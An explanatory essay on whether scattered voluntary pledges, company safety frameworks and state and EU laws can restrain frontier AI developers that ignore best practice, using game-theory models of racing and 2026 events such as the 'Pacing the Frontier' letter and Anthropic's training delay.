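# Can scattered rules and norms restrain AI developers who ignore best practice?

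## The rules and promises that apply to AI developers, and the ways of not complying

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are subject to both promises and laws. Some of the promises are voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that no law required. Others are in policies that each company writes and can change. Since 2025, a few governments have begun to turn parts of these promises into legal duties. The European Union has done so through one large law, and California, New York and Illinois through three smaller ones. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. As of February 2026, most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

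By the middle of 2026, most of the best-known AI developers published a safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk. In that evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had a framework, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not. If DeepSeek's next model turned out to be good at the things its rivals test for, such as finding ways to break into computer systems, whether anyone could make DeepSeek run the tests or publish the results would depend on which rule or promise they relied on, and under several of them nobody could.

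### What best practice means, and where it comes from

Best practice here means the safety measures that experts, standards bodies or leading developers expect of a careful developer. The usual example is testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The companies that signed commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 affirmed a longer list, which includes red-teaming (having people attack a model to find out how it can go wrong), protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from thieves and insiders, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and telling the public what a model can and cannot do. No single body keeps a definitive list of best practices, and experts disagree about what belongs on one.

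The oldest of these rules and promises come from research agendas. A voluntary research agenda is a list of problems that researchers think their field should work on, and people endorse it by signing. The Future of Life Institute published an early one in January 2015, an open letter with an attached paper on research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The paper divided the technical work into verification (whether the system meets its formal specification), validity (whether a system that meets its specification still behaves in unwanted ways), security against manipulation, and control (whether people can correct the system once it is running). Two years later, a conference at Asilomar in California produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which mix research aims with norms of conduct. Under one principle, teams that develop AI should cooperate to avoid cutting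 corners on safety. Under another, systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures.

Neither document committed its signatories to anything an outsider could check. Neither set a deadline, required a report or named anyone to receive one. But such documents can establish which problems a serious researcher is expected to care about, and many of the 2015 headings reappear in the policies that companies now write.

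Those policies, called safety frameworks, are much more specific. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, METR proposed the idea in 2023 and a first developer piloted a framework that September. Most frameworks follow an if-then logic. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests its models against that threshold as they improve, and says beforehand which safeguards it will add if a model crosses it. It also says when the danger would be great enough to hold a model back or stop training. METR counts twelve developers with such a policy, but having a framework is weak evidence that the framework is good. Outsiders have started to grade them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,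 Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve that followed the Seoul summit, and the Future of Life Institute complains that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Standards bodies also publish guidance on managing AI risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 followed the same year. Both describe who in an organisation should be responsible for managing risk, what to document and how to review it, but they leave the organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

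Lawyers use the term soft law for agendas, codes, principles, standards and pledges that set expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own. A statute can attach a penalty to soft law, as California did in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use national and international standards, but it leaves most of the content to them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning. The companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. On this view, the law is also a way to collect evidence for better laws later.

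The European Union combined hard and soft law differently. Its AI Act sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how providers can meet them. Meta declined to sign the code that month, but it must still comply with the act and show its compliance another way.

### The instruments in force

The pledges came first. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release and to share information about risks. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further and included companies in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds.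 The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight but creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. The signatories have since agreed dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

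The laws give someone the power to demand compliance. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Besides the framework, it requires a developer to publish a transparency report for a new model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who work on safety risks may sue if the company retaliates against them for speaking up. The New York and Illinois laws share the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Illinois also requires a yearly independent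 audit of compliance, which California does not. The audits start in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of these requirements. The European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

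| Instrument | Who is bound | Who can enforce it, and the greatest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies at first, others later | Nobody; no penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, later twenty | Nobody; no penalty |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based; the code covers only signatories | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan) |
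| California SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Attorney General; $1 million per violation, for the large developers (National Law Review) |
| New York RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Attorney General; $3 million for a repeat violation, as the governor's office announced in December 2025 |
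| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The state, with yearly independent audits from 2028 (Tam) |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Nobody; no penalty (Mascellino) |

Several of these rules may soon change. On 18 November 2026 California's governor released proposals for the state to set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These are recommendations and have not become law. In Washington the open question is preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but no federal statute overrides them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends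 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is being rewritten. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than itself, an arrangement known as floor preemption.

### Four ways of not complying

The term "non-complying developer" covers at least four situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

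A developer may never have joined a code. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign the Seoul commitments, so neither company broke a promise by publishing no framework, and an auditor would have no Seoul commitments to check them against. Such a company might respond to an invitation to join, a customer who insists on a framework before buying, or a law that applies whether or not the company agrees to it. A company that stays out of one code can still accept much of what is in it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms had made safety promises of their own, similar to the Western ones.

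Other developers made the Seoul promise but did not keep it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from 2025, shows that after the deadline eleven of the twenty signatories had published a framework and seven had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. The other two were harder to classify, because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. In June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had no published framework, and the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

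Z.ai and DeepSeek are both Chinese developers without a framework, but only Z.ai signed a written, dated commitment in Seoul. Critics can publicize its failure to keep that commitment, and any law that punishes companies for misdescribing what they do could also be used against it.

Non-performance can also be partial. xAI signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute complains that no procedure at xAI connects a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, which leaves the thresholds without effect. Counting published frameworks would miss this problem. Measuring how well the signatories have kept their word overall also requires reading the frameworks and finding out what each company did.

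A developer may instead rewrite the promise. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line, and some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These four companies have the highest grades in the index, so the problem is not limited to low-scoring developers. Once a company has changed its framework, it complies with the new text, so an audit against that text finds nothing wrong and a heavier fine for breaking it changes little.

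The Seoul commitments let a signatory change its approach as the science evolves, provided it explains the change in public. Similarly, SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. There is a reasonable case for such clauses, since a test that made sense in 2024 may be useless two years later. But they mean the public can learn that a company has weakened its commitments without being able to prevent it. Preventing it would require someone other than the company to set a minimum standard, as the Californian proposals of November 2026 would have the state do.

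Finally, a developer may be out of reach. The rule exists and carries a penalty, but the developer or its model falls outside it. This happens in several ways:

- The model is too small to count. California's law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, a measure of the total arithmetic involved. A company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 owes nothing under the act, however dangerous the model is.
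- The company does not do business where the rule applies. The EU's powers extend to a provider based anywhere in the world, on condition that it offers its model in the EU.
- The model is already loose. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. A regulator can order the developer to withdraw it, but the copies stay on other people's machines.

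DeepSeek shows how the categories overlap. It never joined the Seoul commitments, and because it releases open-weight models, it may also be partly out of reach. If it offers a model in the EU, the Commission can ask it for information and fine it for refusing. California can ask it for a framework only if it has crossed both the computing and revenue thresholds. Neither authority can do much about copies of a model that DeepSeek has already put online for download. Any remaining leverage is over the chips and cloud services that a developer needs to train its next model.

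The same proposal can therefore look strong or pointless depending on which company its author has in mind. Raising the Californian fine from $1 million to $100 million would give a large American developer more reason to follow its own framework, but would not make it write a stricter one. The fine would still not apply to companies below the thresholds. Export controls on chips can slow a foreign developer that has signed no commitments, but they do little about a domestic developer that has quietly weakened its promises.

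Critics of these scattered rules and norms say they fail because the developers who most need restraint do not comply. Defenders reply that rules that miss some developers still improve the conduct of others and can be tightened later. Others, including President Trump, would leave restraint mainly to the companies.

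## The case that a few defectors defeat any voluntary code

The critics' case is about incentives. It would hold even if every developer sincerely wanted to avoid a disaster, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Following best practice costs a developer time or money.
2. A developer that skips it keeps the gain, while most of the harm, if harm comes, falls on everyone else.
3. A voluntary code cannot punish a developer for staying out or for breaking its word.
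4. The least careful developers therefore stay out, or sign and do little.
5. The careful ones lose ground to them and come under pressure to drop their own precautions.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give good reasons to accept the first two claims. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Safety testing and research use resources that could have gone into building a system faster, and a company may never earn the money back. Markets usually push companies towards safe products, but buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it could harm never bought it. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, any further damage costs it nothing.

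Even so, the second claim is a little too strong. A developer that causes a visible accident damages its reputation, may face lawsuits and may bring regulation on itself. Its employees may also care about more than profit. Askell and her co-authors assume purely profit-driven companies to study a bad case, and they say they don't find the assumption plausible. The claim about punishment is close to true by definition, though customers and journalists can punish a company without any code. The last two claims are predictions, and most of the theory below is about when they come true.

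Research agendas such as the 2015 priorities have a similar problem, because they mostly guide the work of people who already accept them. Laboratory managers who thought the control of advanced systems was a distant worry had no reason to reassign a single engineer, and lost nothing by ignoring an agenda.

The agendas have one advantage, which is that researchers usually publish their results, so a developer that never endorsed an agenda can still use a technique that came out of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) when he explains why he thinks a careful company can improve a whole industry. But if the technique slows a model down or makes it refuse paying customers, a careless developer will save money by leaving it out.

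### Two developers, once and repeatedly

Suppose two developers each decide whether to follow best practice. The numbers below measure how good the result is for each developer, counting everything that developer cares about.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is careless** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

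If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being careless. A therefore does better by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and choosing to be careless is called defection. Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still do better by being careless.

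Real developers interact more than once, which can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each follows a trigger strategy, staying careful as long as the other does and becoming permanently careless after the first breach. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next round relative to the present one. Steady restraint earns 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − *w*). A breach earns 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) shows that restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3*w*, so *w* must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

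A weight of one third is not demanding, since most companies give next year more weight than that. But the required weight depends on the payoffs. If cutting corners alone were worth 10 instead of 4, it would rise to 7/9.

Whether restraint lasts also depends on how soon the other side notices a breach. The calculation above assumes that B sees A's breach after one round. If a developer can cheat for four rounds before anyone finds out, *w* to the fourth power must be at least 1/3, so *w* must be at least 0.76. Slow detection therefore has much the same effect as impatience. An outside inspector who finds a breach early makes restraint easier to sustain, even without the power to fine anyone.

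Finally, retaliation requires a next round. A developer that expects the winner of the current race to take a permanent lead has little reason to fear it. Askell and colleagues worry that very rapid progress could turn a repeated game into something closer to a single play. Dasdan (2025) goes further in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper. He argues that AI development does not meet the conditions that the standard results on repeated games require, which are patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe. That seems too strong a claim about today's developers, who release models every few months and watch each other closely. The claim would be much more plausible if one of them came to believe it was a few months from an unbeatable system.

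### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers choose how careful to be, rather than only between careful and careless as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

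A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility (enmity) between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can win by taking risks.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning rather than losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the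 expected loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know about capability | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
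|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams mean more danger in every row, and less hostility either reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. Less obviously, more knowledge also adds danger here, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When capabilities are public, the leading team bases its safety level on the size of its lead. In equilibrium, *s* = lead/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a rival just behind it takes almost no precautions, while one that is far ahead can take them all.

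Extra teams can slightly lower the risk, however, when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when the teams are friendly and risk-taking matters a lot in the race.

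Every team in this model rates disaster as the worst outcome, yet with five hostile teams the chance of disaster is still 60% or more. That supports the critics' view that sincere concern is not enough. But the model covers a single race with one finishing line, and it leaves out customers and courts. Askell and her co-authors think AI development may instead be a continuing contest to stay ahead, and they point out that companies that enter a market second often do well. If being first is worth less, developers gain less by cutting corners.

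The result about information is also easy to misapply because it concerns knowledge of rivals' capability, not of their safety work. A company that lets rivals check its precautions may build trust without revealing its capability. But developers do advertise their capability. For example, *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that Google claimed first place on a public index of coding agents for a Gemini model it released in November 2026. The bottom row of the table is probably the closest to the present industry.

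### When one developer is enough to cause the harm

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different difficulty, which economists call a weakest-link problem. His example is a low island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how well the whole island is protected, and anyone who builds higher wastes the extra effort.

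For some AI risks, a single defector can defeat a voluntary code. If nine developers train their models to refuse help with a biological weapon and the tenth puts an equally capable model online without safeguards, a would-be attacker will use the tenth. Amodei has used the same reasoning against self-regulation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that compliance should be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicines, because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. By contrast, when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the harm depends on how many people use that chatbot, so each developer that improves its own product prevents some of it. Critics who say that one defector defeats any voluntary code have the first kind of risk in mind, and they sometimes write as though it were the only kind.

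The weakest link does not have to be careless, either. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people can each take some action alone, all of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts only if their own estimate of the net benefit is positive. A harmful action will then happen if even one person overestimates its benefits by enough. If each person independently has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that someone takes the harmful action is 41% with five people and 65% with ten.

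Releasing an open-weight model fits the description well, since nobody can undo it. A penalty would be an odd remedy for a developer that believes it is doing good. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest instead that people in this position should give weight to the fact that others who could have acted held back. This norm is itself voluntary and works only on a developer that respects the others' judgement.

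The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several co-authors study whether pledges change behaviour, using evolutionary models in which many developers race and gradually copy whichever strategy earns the most. In these models, a pledge without a sanction changes little. A developer that signs and then cuts corners earns about as much as one that never signed, so others copy it. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (2022), by Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues, found that pledges led to good outcomes in short races when other developers or an institution punished signatories who broke them. It also found that punishing all risk-taking, including by developers that had made no pledge, could make society worse off by suppressing useful innovation.

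In the two-developer table, a penalty of 2 for breaking a pledge reduces the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 2, and each developer's payoff when both are careless from 1 to −1. Care then becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does. But the penalty applies only to developers that signed the pledge. One that never signed, such as DeepSeek in the case of the Seoul commitments, still gets 4 if it alone is careless.

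### If developers would rather be careful together

The prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoff of 4 in the table, which a developer gets by cutting corners while its rival does not. The true figure could be lower, say 2, because the lone defector may lose customers and employees, face lawsuits, or fear the accident it is making more likely. A developer that expects its rival to be careful would then prefer to be careful too, since it gets 3 rather than 2. If it expects its rival to be careless, it would still prefer to be careless, since it gets 1 rather than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

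In an assurance game, a developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to be careful. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to that. Care earns 3*p* on average and carelessness earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so care is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Askell and colleagues use a general form of this calculation to show that cooperation becomes easier when developers trust each other more, shared restraint is more valuable, being the only careful developer is less harmful to that developer, cheating brings less gain, or an all-out race is less attractive. For instance, if the lone careful developer got 0.5 instead of 0, care would be the better choice whenever the chance of a careful rival was above one in three.

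They don't claim to know which game AI developers are in, and they call it an open question whether the race produces a collective action problem at all. They argue that outsiders and the companies themselves can change the payoffs. They also note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. With the numbers used earlier and *w* at one half, two developers that both follow the trigger strategy earn 6 each over time. A developer that defects against a trigger player earns only 5, so it does better by following the strategy too. If it expects the other to defect from the start, it earns 2 by defecting too and only 1 by starting out careful. Developers with ordinary patience may therefore already be in an assurance game, even if each round tempts them to cheat.

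A code with no penalties can still work if most developers want restraint and only doubt that others will keep to it, because they can use the code to know what to expect of each other. This is the best reply to the critics, because it means the fourth claim doesn't follow from the third.

The reply gets weaker, though, as the number of developers grows. Suppose ten developers are in an assurance game in which being careful is worthwhile only if all the others are careful too. If each thinks every other developer is 90% likely to be careful, and treats those chances as independent, the chance that all nine are careful is 39%. That is below one half, so each developer races, although all ten would have preferred restraint. And if one of the ten prefers to race, and the others know it, reassurance among the other nine will not help as long as one careless developer is enough to cause the harm.

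### What developers said and did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatories. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for a deliberate slowdown do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios compared the situation to a game theory problem in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, said that nobody is willing to stop alone, so everyone has to coordinate.

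A statement is evidence of what a company wants only if a company that wanted something else would have lost something by making it. By that standard the letter is weak evidence, because it commits no company to anything. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the signatories as asking for help with a plan to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios, so its employees ran little risk by signing. The share of employees who signed also varied by company. A count that thezvi reproduces found 9.8% of Anthropic's employees on the list, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, and thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

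The signatories may have been sincere, even though the evidence about their companies' wishes is weak. *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) rejects the suggestion that they were hyping their products or trying to capture the regulators. O'Callahan signed the letter, knows some of the other signatories and believes they meant it. He may well be right, but sincere people can still be caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The letter may have mattered more for what the companies learned from it about each other. Askell and her co-authors think that cooperation often cannot begin until each party knows that the others share its concern, and after July no one at these companies could doubt that many people at their rivals did.

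In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. This was a sensible place to start under the trigger strategy, because breaches are noticed sooner when evaluators work inside a company.

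Amodei's rivals responded warmly, but none agreed to limit his own company's pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei but added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead hold back what they develop, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman's promise is the most informative, since a developer with something to hide would not want inspectors. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that by mid-October six researchers from METR were working inside Anthropic on these terms, and that Anthropic and its competitors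 had meanwhile kept announcing more powerful models.

Anthropic made the biggest sacrifice on 30 November, when it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build later ones. Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, observed that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants a law to require. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The same site reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

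In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no company would choose to delay alone, so either Anthropic's payoffs are different or the delay hurt it less than it seems. Both explanations have some support. Amodei writes that candidates often join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. If he is right, responsible practices help a company recruit, a benefit the simple payoff table leaves out. But he is describing his own company, and thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company which leads by example also makes others race faster towards superintelligence. Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though share prices move for many reasons.

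A leader also has selfish reasons to want everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to pace it. An agreed limit could protect its position. This objection is much stronger against a limit on everyone than against a delay Anthropic imposed only on itself, which gives rivals time to catch up. But Amodei describes his company's measures as experiments rather than lasting commitments, according to Diario TI, and Anthropic has already dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

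The 2026 record suggests that several leading developers would prefer shared restraint to an all-out race. It is much less clear that they would keep to it if they could gain by cheating. A failure to coordinate would not prove that they wouldn't, since competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support. That support was lacking in September, when President Trump rejected a slowdown, while China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto.

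### Who concludes that only binding rules will do

Amodei now belongs in this group, although he still favours voluntary standards while legislation is pending. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing in September that laws take time and that companies should work together in the meantime. By November he wanted Congress to require testing and audits, and to let regulators block a dangerous model.

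Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. Karpf does not trust the industry to police itself and thinks regulation has to change what the market rewards. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories the weakest in design, although he also considers them the ones that govern the most capable systems in practice. His ratings are one analyst's judgement.

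Some lawmakers who have passed binding rules still see value in voluntary action. In a September 2026 statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to work together to prevent a catastrophe. Dasdan, by contrast, doubts that even the standard legal remedies can overcome the competition between companies and countries. His argument suggests that a statute alone will not solve the problem, because a national law leaves countries competing with one another.

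### How to tell which game developers are in

A developer's support for a binding law shows that it prefers shared restraint to a shared race, but not what it would do without the law. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers prefer 3 each to 1 each, so both would vote for a rule that binds them both. They would also vote for it in the assurance game.

The better test is what a developer does once it has good evidence that its rivals are holding back. In an assurance game it also holds back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it tries to get ahead. Anthropic's delay is a small test of this, if evaluators can confirm that the delay is real. A comparable delay by OpenAI or Google, started before any law required it, would be evidence for the assurance game. If they used the weeks to widen a lead, that would be evidence against it, although one round is limited evidence and a company might speed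 up for unrelated reasons.

Developers could also run the test deliberately. A company could promise to delay its next training run by three months if two named rivals did the same and evaluators inside all three companies confirmed it. The company would lose nothing if the rivals refused. If they accepted, each company would know that the others had paused, because the evaluators could see whether anyone had started training.

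## The case for imperfect measures anyway

Defenders of pledges, standards and modest state laws compare them with what would happen without them. By that standard, a measure that some developers ignore can be well worth having, provided it makes the others more careful and doesn't make the ones who ignore it much more dangerous. That conclusion would change if a weak measure replaced a stronger one that was about to pass. Critics of voluntary codes tend to compare them with a binding rule that every developer obeys, but no such rule exists, and a treaty covering both American and Chinese developers looks a long way off.

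People with different politics hold this view. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call California's SB 53 "a critical first step" and say more should follow. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually distrusts regulation, calls the White House accord of September 2026 "a valuable building block". It likes that companies can choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any.

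### What four careful developers out of five achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if they are careless and a 2% chance if they are careful. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so a disaster at one developer doesn't change the chance of a disaster at another. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus the chance that all five avoid one. If all five are careless, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41.0%.

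| Careful developers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one disaster | 41.0% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 23.8% | 17.0% | 9.6% |

Four careful developers still achieve about three quarters of the risk reduction that all five would, even if the fifth ignores best practice. The critics are right to worry about the fifth, because it is responsible for more than half of the remaining risk.

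The table assumes that the fifth developer carries on as before, but it might not. If the careful four release their models later or turn away some customers, then business, investment and engineers may move to the fifth, which grows faster and takes bigger risks. If its risk rises from 10% to 30%, the total is 35.4%, and most of the benefit is gone. If its risk rises above about 36%, the total is higher than 41.0%, and the four would have done better not to restrain themselves.

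That is a large rise, but smaller rises can do as much damage when more rivals react. If only one developer is careful and each of the other four goes from 10% to 11.9%, the benefit disappears. A lone example is therefore more fragile than a broad agreement. This also gives some support to thezvi's complaint that a company leading by example can make others race faster.

So the argument is strongest for precautions that lose a developer few customers, such as reporting incidents or giving evaluators access. These shift little work to careless rivals, whereas a long pause would shift more.

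The argument also depends on the kind of harm. Against a weakest-link risk, such as misuse by an attacker who will choose whichever model lacks safeguards, four careful developers don't reduce the danger if a careless fifth has an equally capable model. But if the fifth needs another year to build one, the others' restraint gives everyone else a year to fix vulnerable software or stock up on vaccines.

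### Promising to hold back if others do

A developer that fears falling behind its competitors can make a conditional commitment, a promise to restrain itself if enough others do the same. Treaties often work like this. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals.

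Conditions of this kind can produce restraint that good examples cannot. Suppose that, of the five developers above, A will always be careful and E never will. B and C will each be careful if at least two others are, and D will be careful if at least three others are. If they all wait to see what the others do, only A is careful, because B and C each see one careful rival and need two. The total risk is then 35.7%.

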